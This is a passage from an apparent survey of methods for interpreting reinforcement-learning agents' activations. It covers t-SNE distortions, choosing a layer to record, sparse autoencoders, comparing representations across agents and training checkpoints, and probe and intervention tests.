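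Jaderberg and colleagues used data from the game engine, not activations, to discover behaviours such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. A recurrent network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a mixture of 32 Gaussians sorted the clips into clusters. The researchers then counted how often each agent showed each behaviour.

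Using game features let the researchers include human players, whose neural activity nobody had recorded. The human profile was closest to the agent's profile after 200,000 of its 450,000 training games. The researchers also marked where three of the behaviours fell on the activation map. This connects the game features to the activations, but the researchers did not cluster the activations to see whether the same behaviours would appear.

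### How two-dimensional maps distort activations

The t-SNE maps in these studies can exaggerate clusters, hide them or change their arrangement. t-SNE starts by calculating how strongly each point i counts every other point j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between two activation vectors, and the sum covers all points except i. The algorithm adjusts the width σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then averages the two values for each pair, one calculated from each point, and arranges the points on the map so that a similar calculation using map distances gives similar values.

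Only relative closeness matters in this formula. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible maps unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Suppose there are two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, and the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but t-SNE can still draw the same map with two separate clusters.

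The silhouette score is a standard measure of separation. For each point, it equals (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In this example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. A wide gap on a t-SNE map is therefore weak evidence of how far apart the activations are.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give examples in which it hides strong clusters, and changing its settings or using a better optimiser doesn't help. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data, but Yang, Chen and Corander found that real datasets often violate the assumptions behind such guarantees.

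Small changes in the data can also have large effects on the map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, and changing the squared distances by about 1% produced completely different maps. When they added one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, the clusters disappeared from the map. In high dimensions, the centre can be closer to every point than most points are to each other, so the added point becomes a neighbour of every other point. Activations may be less fragile than this, but maps of real agents can also be unstable. When Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal halved the number of CoinRun moments or changed the random seed, the arrangement of their t-SNE map changed drastically.

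t-SNE could make an agent's most unusual moments look typical, which is a particular problem for anyone looking for rare failures. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point far from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In their experiments, distant points often ended up inside ordinary clusters.

Adding a constant to the squared distances preserves the order of each point's neighbours, so in this case the map distorts how far apart points are but not which are closest. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two usually changes which points are closest as well. Researchers can check this by looking up a moment's nearest neighbours in the original activations. They can also cluster the original activations and use the map only for display. These proofs concern t-SNE and don't automatically apply to PaCMAP or to reductions that keep 13 dimensions.

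### Where the number of clusters comes from

The number of clusters depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the agent.

| Study | What the clusters group | Number | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues, by eye | Atari activations on a t-SNE map | 9 to 11 per game | groups that the researchers marked |
| Zahavy and colleagues, automatic | map coordinates and value estimate | 15 to 25 | range that the researchers searched |
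| Remman and Lekkas | Mountain Car activations, raw or reduced | 17 or 42 | neighbour settings and reduction |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | compressed two-second clips of game features | 32 | number of Gaussians in the mixture |

Zahavy and colleagues limited their search to between 15 and 25 clusters because they found smaller models too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse. TRACLUS users don't have to choose the number of clusters, but they do have to choose ε and a minimum number of neighbours. Remman and Lekkas chose ε by minimising the entropy of the neighbour counts, which favours a distance at which some segments have many more neighbours than others. This rule makes the choice repeatable, but it produced very different numbers of clusters before and after PaCMAP.

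Boundaries between clusters can be more stable than the number of clusters. Many of the boundaries among the 17 Mountain Car clusters remained among the 42, and the automatic Breakout clusters were consistent with those Zahavy and colleagues marked by hand. A boundary is better evidence of a real difference in the activations than any single cluster count if it persists when the seed, the sample of episodes and the clustering settings change.

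## Which layer should be recorded, and in what form?

Many studies cluster activations from only the last hidden layer, but another layer of the same network can give very different groups. Early layers tend to group moments with similar observations, while late layers group them more by what the agent is about to do.

### From pixels to action scores

Each layer performs a simple calculation, so it can make only limited changes to which moments have similar activations. The first layer of an image network combines the pixels in small patches, so frames that look alike produce similar activations there. The last hidden layer is tied to the action because the output layer can only add up its activations with fixed weights. Two moments with nearly the same activations in that layer therefore get nearly the same action scores.

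Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, measured this change in DQNs trained on Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. They passed frames from human players' games through the networks and used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each layer, they calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of frames. They did the same for the pixels, then correlated the two lists of distances. Both lists have one entry per pair of frames, so RSA can compare signals with different numbers of units.

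In Pong and Space Invaders, distances between first-layer activations correlated with pixel distances at about 0.9. For the last hidden layer in Space Invaders, the correlation was −0.16. In Pong, the researchers also recorded the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity by hand. Distances based on these features correlated at 0.53 with distances in the third layer and 0.55 with those in the fourth, but only 0.06 with pixel distances. The ball covers so few pixels that its position barely affects the pixel distance between two frames.

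Enduro, a driving game, didn't fit this pattern, because all four hidden layers arranged the frames in much the same way. Brain scans also give mixed support for a fixed order. In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) used three game-playing networks to predict the brain activity of people playing such games. The order of the layers matched the brain's stages from visual input to motor response, most closely in the most advanced network. Cross and colleagues had found no clear match in Pong or Enduro. A layer's position is therefore only a rough guide to what it encodes.

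A layer can also look well organised because its input already was. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) compares trained and untrained policies on a task that involves picking up an object. A network with random weights placed moments with similar rewards close together when its input was a compact code of the camera image, but not when its input was the full image. An untrained control, like the one in the capture-the-flag study, is therefore worth including.

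### The virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, compared several layers of one network across different tasks and timescales. The network controls a simulated rat whose body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom. It receives a 64 by 64 pixel image from a camera on the rat's head, along with body measurements such as joint angles and paw contacts. The same network learned four tasks:

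- run along a corridor and jump over gaps
- collect orbs in a maze
- climb out of a hilly bowl
- touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100

The network receives no label for the task and must infer it from the camera image. Small encoders process the image and the body measurements, and their output enters a recurrent layer called the core. The core feeds one to three more recurrent layers, called the policy layers, which determine the movements. The policy layers also receive observations through shortcuts that bypass the core. The core is trained only to help predict the return, because errors in the policy layers don't adjust its weights.

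Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials of each task for every version of the network. They described the rat's movements with wavelets, which measure how strongly a signal oscillates at each frequency around a given moment. The fast features cover 5 to 25 oscillations per second, and the slow features cover 0.3 to 5. They also recorded posture, joint speeds and the forces that move the joints.

Movement has no natural units like the separate pictures in a vision experiment, so the researchers adapted RSA as follows:

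1. Choose one set of behavioural features, such as fast movement, and use k-means to sort all time steps into 50 clusters.
2. Average each unit's activity within each cluster. A layer with 128 units gives a table X with 50 rows and 128 columns.
3. Average the behavioural features within the same clusters to get a second table, Y, also with 50 rows.
4. Subtract each column's mean, then multiply every pair of rows entry by entry and add up the products. This gives two 50 by 50 similarity tables, K for the layer and L for the behaviour.
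5. Compare K and L using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

The formula for CKA is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern of similarities. Suppose there are three clusters: running, turning and rearing. One unit has average activities of 3, 2 and 1, and the rat's average speeds are 5, 2 and 2. Subtracting the means gives (1, 0, −1) and (2, −1, −1). The top of the fraction is 9 and the bottom is 2 × 6 = 12, so CKA is 0.75. With one unit and one feature, CKA is the squared correlation.

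Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves CKA unchanged, so it doesn't matter which unit carries which part of the pattern. This makes CKA useful for comparing separately trained agents, although the result still depends on how each unit is scaled.

Replacing Y with another layer's activity measures how similar the two layers are. To compare one layer across two tasks, the researchers used only the behaviours that occurred in both tasks.

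| | Core | Policy layers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fluctuations | 1 to 10 seconds | less than a second |
| Link to movement | moderate, stronger for slow features | stronger for fast features |
| Activity across tasks | clearly different in each task | partly shared |
| Effect of disabling units during a spinning jump | the jump continued but sometimes missed the orb | the jump broke down |

In networks with three policy layers, the first layer was linked more strongly to slow features and the last to fast ones. Activity was more similar across tasks in networks with only one policy layer, perhaps because a smaller network has to reuse more of its activity.

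Even the last policy layer didn't strongly encode the forces on the joints. Its activity matched posture and behaviour better, so a layer close to the output isn't necessarily a copy of the action. This may be partly because the researchers recorded the LSTMs' cells, which hold the network's memory, rather than their output. A gate controls how much of each cell passes to the next stage, and the gated output might have matched the forces more closely.

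The core and policy layers may differ because the core comes earlier in the network or because it has a different training objective. If the core had been trained to choose movements, its activity might have varied faster and differed less between tasks. The rat's fast movements were also more alike across tasks than its slow ones, so a layer that follows fast movement will tend to look more similar across tasks. Restricting the comparison to behaviours found in both tasks reduces this problem but may not remove it. The frequency analysis used ten-second windows, so it couldn't have picked out fluctuations with longer periods.

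CKA scores for fast and slow features are also based on different groupings, because each set of features produces its own 50 clusters. Averaging within a cluster removes any differences between its moments. The disabling test uses neither clusters nor CKA. The researchers held up to 64 units of a layer at their average values between the two touches and observed the effect. They analysed only two trained networks this way, but the results are consistent with a core that helps direct behaviour and policy layers that produce it.

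Clustering single time steps could also split one behaviour into several clusters. In the recordings, units in both the core and the policy layers peaked one after another throughout the interval between the two touches of the orb, so one behaviour was a path through the space of activations. Clustering segments, as Remman and Lekkas did in Mountain Car, avoids some of this splitting.

### Spatial activity in a water maze

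The last hidden layer may not be the clearest one, even when it is closest to the decision. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) simulates a standard test in which a mouse searches a pool for a platform hidden under the water. The simulated agent moves in a square and sees along 12 lines, each giving the colour and distance of the nearest wall or poster. In most experiments, the only landmark is one small poster. The agent's network has a recurrent layer that feeds two branches, an actor that chooses actions and another that estimates the return. Each branch has two further layers, and every layer has 16 units.

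The researchers looked for units that were active in particular places, like the place cells in a rodent's brain. They ran each agent from 216 starting positions and calculated a map for every unit. The value at a point x on the map is

a(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−d(x, yⱼ)/20)

where zⱼ is the unit's activation at time step j, yⱼ is the agent's position at that step, d is distance and N is the number of steps. They then subtracted the map's average. They found the most striking maps in the first actor layer after the recurrent layer, not in the second, which feeds the output. A possible reason is that the second layer has to arrange its activations for choosing among four actions, and many places call for the same action.

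This finding rests on visual judgement. Liu and Borisyuk devised a score for how clearly a map separates active from inactive regions, but they report it only for the layer they had already chosen. The maps also depend on the agent's route, and agents that moved in circles produced circular maps. The printed formula increases this dependence because it divides by the total number of steps instead of the sum of the weights. A unit with the same positive activation everywhere would appear most active wherever the agent spent the most time.

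*Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition* feeds a network 100,000 random states and actions, spread evenly over the possible values, and averages each unit's activity by location. The agent's route therefore does not affect the averages, which also cover places the agent never visits. This method is harder to apply to a recurrent network, because a random state comes with no history.

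Liu and Borisyuk's agents took direct routes more often when their units responded clearly to direction. Clear responses to location were less strongly linked to direct routes. The platform was always in the south-east corner, so information about direction may have been more useful to the agents than information about their exact position. The best layer for finding place-like units might therefore have been the wrong one for explaining how these agents succeeded.

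### Sparse autoencoders

Once a researcher has chosen a layer, its individual units may still be hard to interpret. A network can represent more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of several quantities, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains for robot policies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer vector z, the code, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder assigns a direction to each entry and adds up these directions, multiplied by the entries, to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

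‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous entries. β sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two units, but the network uses three directions in it: (1, 0) for "goal near", (−0.5, 0.87) for "threat near" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "fuel low". The activation vector (−1, 1.74) is hard to interpret unit by unit, but it is twice the "threat near" direction, so the code (0, 2, 0) reconstructs it perfectly. The code (1, 3, 1) does too, because the three directions sum to zero. The second term is 2β for the first code and 5β for the second, so training favours the code with a single active entry.

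The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't depend on what the agent does. If a layer contains a brightness unit that has no effect on the action, the SAE still has to reconstruct it and may use an entry of its code to do so. Sparse codes can therefore be easy to interpret but unrelated to behaviour.

### Adding the action scores to the loss

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to favour codes that also predict the agent's choices. They studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it sorts nine objects into four buckets. The correct bucket depends on an object's shape and on a hidden rule that stays the same throughout an episode:

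| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The only feedback the agent gets is whether the game accepts or rejects each move. Its network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and takes the current board and up to eight earlier rounds as input. A sensible agent would try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it. The trained agent does this in the examples that Tan and colleagues show. In one, it puts a triangle in bucket 2, gets a rejection and then puts a triangle in bucket 3.

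The researchers trained an SAE on the activations from which the agent chooses an object and a bucket. Their loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σᵢ |zᵢ| + α ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the agent's vector of action scores, G is a linear function that predicts these scores from the code, and α is 0.1. If two codes reconstruct the activations equally well, the third term favours the one that predicts the action scores better. The SAE can still keep information that is irrelevant to the action, because the first term rewards reconstructing all of the activations.

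To test the code, Tan and colleagues treated the agent's choice of a particular shape or bucket as a concept. They selected entries for which the concept was present at least 80% of the time the entry was active. Recall is the share of decisions with the concept present when at least one selected entry was also active. Group precision is the share of decisions with at least one selected entry active when the concept was also present.

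| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The entries for a bucket were always active when the agent chose that bucket, but almost half of their combined activity occurred when it chose another. Each entry is precise by itself, but the entries' different errors add up when they are combined. The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive because the bucket is part of the action, and the third term trained the code to predict the action scores.

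Some single entries were more informative. One was active at the start of episodes, when the agent put circles in bucket 1, and these moves succeeded about half the time. This fits an agent testing rule 2 before it knows which rule applies. Another was active when the agent correctly put squares in bucket 2, as rule 1 requires. The bucket or the shape alone would not distinguish an initial test from a later move made knowing the rule. But the researchers based these descriptions on the 64 decisions that activated each entry most, so the descriptions may not hold when an entry is only weakly active.

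Tan and colleagues don't report an SAE trained without the action term, so their results don't show how much the term helped. Repeating the tests with α set to 0 would show this. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), which deals with groups of robots, instead trains an SAE with the ordinary loss, then uses measurements such as velocity to choose the entries relevant to each behaviour. One code can then serve several purposes, but it may lack an entry for a behaviour that accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

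### Doubts about how researchers evaluate sparse codes

Nobody knows which quantities a trained network represents, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six such measures from a widely used test suite for language models. Two failed badly. With some settings, their scores fell as an SAE trained longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction alone. Tan and colleagues use their own measures, which Chanin didn't check.

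Sparse codes also have so many entries that some can match a bucket by chance. Suppose 1,000 entries are each active in just five decisions and are unrelated to the chosen bucket. If the agent chooses each of four buckets equally often, it will choose a given bucket in at least four of the five active decisions for about 16 of these entries, enough for them to pass an 80% precision threshold.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem by giving every entry an artificial twin that has similar correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the outcome. An entry passes if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its twin. Enkhbayar applied the test to the 512 most active entries in a small language model's SAE, where the outcome was whether a film review was positive. The test was designed to keep the expected share of false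 discoveries below 10%, and 129 entries passed. The result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because an entry for grammar could be real and still not help predict whether a review is positive.

### Choosing a layer

The virtual rodent and the water maze suggest choosing a layer by measurement instead of taking the last one by default. A researcher could proceed as follows:

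1. Define the job and its timescale. Separating a search from an approach may require a signal that changes over seconds, while separating the phases of a stride requires one that changes within a fraction of a second.
2. Record several layers in the same episodes, including any recurrent state. Four layers of 128 units need only 512 numbers per time step. For an LSTM, record both the cells and the gated output.
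3. Measure how quickly each layer changes, using windows longer than the behaviour of interest. A layer that changes much faster than the behaviour will probably split it, and one that changes much more slowly may merge it with its neighbours.
4. Measure what each layer resembles, using RSA with the observations, the actions and features relevant to the job. If the layers have the same format, passing each one through the network's own output stage also gives an estimate of the action at that depth, as *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does for robot policies.
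5. Choose the layer on some episodes and report its score on others. The best of 20 layers will often look better than it is because of luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) guards against this with nested cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a layer on one part of the data and tests it on another.
6. Run the same analysis on the raw observations, the actions and an untrained copy of the network. If one of these does equally well, the trained layer adds nothing for this job.
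7. Choose the form last. The ordinary activations are enough for clustering or for predicting a known quantity. An SAE is worth trying when the aim is to find separate quantities that nobody has listed in advance, preferably with several random seeds and with and without the action term.

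## Can activations be compared between agents or training stages?

A researcher can't compare two networks' activations number by number, even if the networks have the same layers and the agents behave identically. The twelfth number in one network's hidden vector has no fixed relation to the twelfth number in the other's. Any comparison has to rely on something the networks share, such as their inputs.

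### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

In the earlier network with two hidden units, h1 responds to a near goal, h2 responds to a near threat, and the agent moves right if h1 + h2 is greater than 0. When the goal is near and the threat is far away, the activations are (4, 0). Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes these activations to (0, 4). The sum stays the same for every observation, so the agent acts exactly as before. However, the two vectors are 5.7 apart, the same distance that separated a near goal from a near threat in the original network.

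The 64 units of a typical hidden layer can be reordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways without changing the policy. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes two separately trained networks end up with the same order.

Hidden units have no fixed scale either. The ReLU units in this example output max(0, x), so multiplying x by 10 also multiplies the output by 10, and dividing the unit's outgoing weight by 10 cancels the effect. If the goal unit of the swapped network is rescaled this way, the moment produces (0, 40), which is a distance of 40.2 from (4, 0), but the action is the same. Clustering the pooled activations of two such networks could therefore group the moments by network instead of by behaviour.

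Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, show how incompatible agents trained on the same task can be. They trained agents on CarRacing, a driving game with images as input, and split each network into an encoder (the image layers) and a controller (the rest). Then they connected one agent's encoder to the controller of another agent, trained with the same green background but a different random seed. Complete agents scored 829 on average, but these mixed pairs scored only 175.

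### The Atari Model Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games. Two of the algorithms adjust a policy directly, three learn action values, and two are evolutionary, meaning they change the weights at random and favour changes that raise the score. The networks have similar layers, but each training run produces its own representation, so the accompanying software makes a separate t-SNE map of hidden activations for each agent.

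The researchers put several agents on one map by using the game's memory instead of activations. Its 1,024 bits contain the full state of the game and mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. On the map for Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained with A2C and with an evolutionary algorithm called ES covered similar regions, while agents trained with Ape-X, a value-based algorithm, occupied a different one. Videos showed that the A2C and ES agents had settled on the same poor strategy. The map shows which game states the agents reached, so agents that overlap on it could still have very different activations.

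Such and colleagues also trained image classifiers to identify, from a single greyscale frame, which algorithm had trained the agent. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, averaged 0.88 in Seaquest and ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 across 13 games. In Seaquest, the classifier most often confused A2C, ES and the other evolutionary algorithm with one another. They tested the classifiers on 20% of the collected frames. If those came from the same episodes as the training frames, part of the score may reflect the similarity of neighbouring frames rather than differences in how the agents play.

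### Comparing distances between the same inputs

RSA and CKA don't need common axes, because they measure the distances between inputs within each network, then compare those distances across networks. Reordering the units doesn't change the distances, but rescaling individual units does. For example, the angle between the activation vectors (4, 4) and (4, 0) is 45°, but it falls to about 6° if the first unit's output is 10 times as large.

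Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, used this approach to compare two agents that had both learned to solve a maze from images. One used the value-based DQN and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Their networks had the same layers up to the output. The researchers recorded the activations for every position in the maze and measured the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, for two kinds of pairs:

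- positions with the same best action
- positions that are equivalent if one relabels the actions, such as two mirror-image cells where going up from one has the same consequences as going right from the other

The DQN agent had similar activations for equivalent positions but not for positions that only shared a best action. The PPO agent showed the opposite pattern. Overlap between the two kinds of pairs can't explain PPO's result, because only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent. Clustering each agent's activations would therefore probably produce quite different groups, even though both agents solve the maze.

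DQN also learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns from recent episodes. To test whether this explained the difference in their activations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent on a smaller maze, using an algorithm that learns values from recent episodes. Its activations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference comes from what the agent learns to predict or choose. DQN and PPO also differed in the same way in CartPole and Pong, although DQN's pattern was weaker in Pong.

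Differences between agents trained with the same algorithm may also come from what they learned to do, not just from their random starting weights. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an initial preference for one action changes how features interfere with each other in PPO networks with a very narrow layer. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes from such experiments that agreement between agents with different seeds can depend on the policies they reach.

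A change in a similarity score such as CKA does not always mean that the network does something different. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural recordings from different subjects, cites earlier evidence that CKA can change substantially without a corresponding change in a network's function. In the study's own experiments, training a model to increase CKA between subjects raised the score on the training batches but did not increase agreement on new data.

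### Learning an alignment

A researcher who wants to put two agents' activations in the same space can learn a map from one to the other. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, call their version SAPS. It fits the equation

activations of agent B ≈ R × activations of agent A + b

where R is a matrix and b is a vector. In the two-unit example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers and multiplies the goal value by 10 would turn (4, 0) into (0, 40). A pure rotation or reflection could correct the order but not the scale.

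Fitting the map requires pairs of observations that mean the same thing to both agents, called anchors. The researchers either recoloured the images or replayed the same actions in two versions of the game with the same random seed. Replaying works only if the game is deterministic, so anchors are harder to obtain in games that involve chance. There must also be enough anchors to determine the map. With 64 units per network, predicting each of agent B's units requires 64 weights and one offset, and each anchor pair gives one equation for these 65 unknowns. A map fitted to a few dozen anchors could therefore match them perfectly and fail on other observations.

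Alignment raised the CarRacing score of the mixed pairs from 175 to 822, almost the same as for complete agents. The average cosine similarity between matching frames rose from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. The driving score is the better evidence, because adding b can make all vectors point in a similar direction, even for frames that don't match. Comparing mismatched frames after alignment would show how much of the increase in similarity comes from this.

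In LunarLander, matching frames also became much more similar, but the agents performed badly. With the same white background and gravity, alignment raised the average score from −413 to 19, while complete agents scored 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a small mismatch can send the lander off course and cause a crash. A map accurate enough to group similar moments may therefore be too inaccurate for control, but these experiments tested only control.

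The earlier R3L method avoids fitting a map. It replaces each activation vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the activations for a fixed set of anchors:

z = (sim(h, a₁), sim(h, a₂), …, sim(h, a_d))

Here h is the agent's activation vector and each a is the same network's vector for one anchor. The first number means the same thing in both agents because it is always the similarity to the first anchor. Researchers can calculate these lists for trained agents, but a controller can use them only if it was trained on such lists. The lists are also sensitive to the scale of individual units because cosine similarity is.

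### Separate probes, matched units and weights

Researchers can also compare networks without common axes by training a separate probe for each one. To read how near the goal is, a probe would use the weights (1, 0) for the original two-unit network and (0, 0.1) for the swapped and rescaled one, and both would give the same answer. The researcher then compares the probes' accuracy, as Jaderberg and colleagues did for their two capture-the-flag agents. This works only for quantities chosen in advance. The researcher must also test both probes on the same inputs, because an agent that visits more varied places may give its probe a harder task.

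In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) instead tried to match individual units between networks. They recorded every unit's activations in small CartPole networks, each with 30 hidden units, on the same 10,000 states. They then correlated the units' absolute activations, a measure that doesn't depend on the activations' scale. They paired the units twice, once giving each unit its own partner and once letting several units share their best match. The "convergence distance" is the difference between the two total correlations.

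| Networks compared | Average survival | Distance in hidden layer | Distance in output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good ones | about 191 steps | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Ten bad ones | about 29 steps | 3.13 | 0.09 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that good agents learn similar representations but make different decisions, while bad agents do the reverse. The evidence about representations is weak, because the distances of 2.75 and 3.13 differ by much less than their standard deviations of 1.96 and 1.7. The distance measure is also doubtful, because it is zero both for identical networks and for two networks with no correlated units between them. The output units did not need matching, since "left" and "right" mean the same for every agent.

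The same paper represents whole agents by their weights. The researchers trained 74,000 CartPole networks, then trained an autoencoder to compress each network's 212 weights into 32 numbers, called the agent embedding. The autoencoder could turn new embeddings into working networks, and moving from a bad agent's embedding towards a good one's often improved survival. In many other cases, the networks in between performed far worse or far better than both agents.

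Weights have the same ordering problem as activations. Reordering the 30 hidden units gives a different list of 212 weights for the same policy, and the autoencoder received the lists without any correction for this. The method also failed when Chang and colleagues tried it on larger networks, image classifiers with 21,840 weights. The classifiers in the training set all had more than 95% accuracy, but none of the generated ones exceeded 30%. Even a successful embedding would describe an agent as a whole and could not separate the phases of an episode.

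### How activations change during training

Checkpoints, which are saved versions of one agent, share a starting point, so their units are easier to match than those of separate agents. But training can still change how the network encodes every input. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls this "coordinate drift". The drift affects R3L because the anchors' activations change while the controller is learning to use them. R3L therefore averages these activations over successive updates to slow the drift.

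*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* examines snapshots of agents learning to pick up an object with a robot arm. McInroe and colleagues recorded 64 hidden activations per step from successful episodes, reduced them to three dimensions with PCA, and coloured the points by reward. When the object was always in the same place, the points from an agent trained on camera images looked disordered at first and became more organised between episodes 5,000 and 10,000. The agent made little progress before episode 5,000 and succeeded about 20% of the time by episode 10,000.

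When the object's position and orientation varied, the image-based agent's activations collapsed to a single point by episode 5,000. They were still there at episode 20,000, and the agent never learned the task. A change of coordinates can't explain this, because reordering units or multiplying them by positive numbers never makes different vectors identical. The output layers receive only these 64 numbers, so if the vectors are identical, the agent chooses its actions with the same probabilities whatever the camera shows.

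McInroe and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an organised representation before it can learn a good policy. Their snapshots are too far apart to show which came first, because both changes in the first task happened within the same 5,000 episodes. Halvagal and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, since the patterns that distinguished their agents appeared before performance peaked, but the earlier change didn't necessarily cause the later one.

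Some internal changes happen long before an agent's rewards improve. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents whose image layers keep their random starting weights. In these agents, the set of active units in the next layer (5 to 26 of 64) settled 35 to 105 million steps before rewards improved. Rescaling can't switch a unit on or off, so comparing which units are active is more robust between checkpoints than measuring a distance between activations. In ordinary agents, 43 to 64 of the units stayed active, so the set of active units was much less informative.

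### Telling coordinates, visited states and behaviour apart

Suppose the two-unit agent's average activations change from (4, 0) at one checkpoint to (0, 4) at the next. The units may have swapped roles, the agent may now spend its time near threats instead of goals, or the network may respond differently to the same situations. Running both checkpoints on the same observations helps distinguish these explanations.

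| What changed | Activations on fixed inputs | Distances between fixed inputs | Actions on fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the units | change | same | same |
| Only the visited states | same | same | same |
| Scale or arrangement of activations, but not the policy | change | usually change | same |
| The policy | usually change | usually change | change |

The table shows that distances alone can't distinguish a new policy from a new internal arrangement, so the researcher also needs the action probabilities or scores. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation on the fixed inputs removes differences in scale.

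The states an agent visits can change even when its weights don't. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) tested the same trained networks with two methods, sampling actions from the policy and always taking the most probable action. On new levels of the game Miner, sampling scored 5.93, always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, and random play scored 1.17. Recording activations from one checkpoint under each method could therefore produce very different averages.

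The choice of fixed inputs also affects the answer. *PRISM* (2026) compared language models before and after an intermediate stage of training. In the final layer, CKA was about 0.63 on maths problems but 0.89 on Wikipedia text, so the change looked larger on the maths problems. For a game-playing agent, the fixed set should include states that each checkpoint visits. Results should be reported separately for each checkpoint's states, because an average could hide a change that appears in only one group. For a recurrent agent, the fixed inputs need to be histories instead of single observations.

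Researchers who want to compare checkpoints later should store these inputs as well as the activations. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a system that learns a series of tasks and keeps an archive of past behaviour as vectors. Whenever training changes the encoder that produces the vectors, the system recalculates the whole archive from the original trajectories so that old and new behaviour stay comparable.

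## How can one check that activations reflect what drives the agent?

Researchers can cluster, align and compare activations without learning whether the agent uses the information in them. A probe could read brightness perfectly from the unused unit in the earlier network, even though brightness never affected an action. Researchers who report finding a quantity in an agent's activations could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

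| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the quantity in readable form | a probe | accurate predictions on new episodes |
| Training made the quantity easier to read | the same probe on raw observations and on an untrained network | clearly lower scores for both |
| The agent uses the quantity | an intervention on activations or weights | actions change in the way the quantity predicts |

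In Mountain Car, for example, a probe could predict from the hidden activations whether the car is rolling right. But the sign of the observed velocity already gives the answer, so a high score would reveal little about the network. The untrained network serves as a separate control, as in the capture-the-flag study.

### Probing a Sokoban agent for its plans

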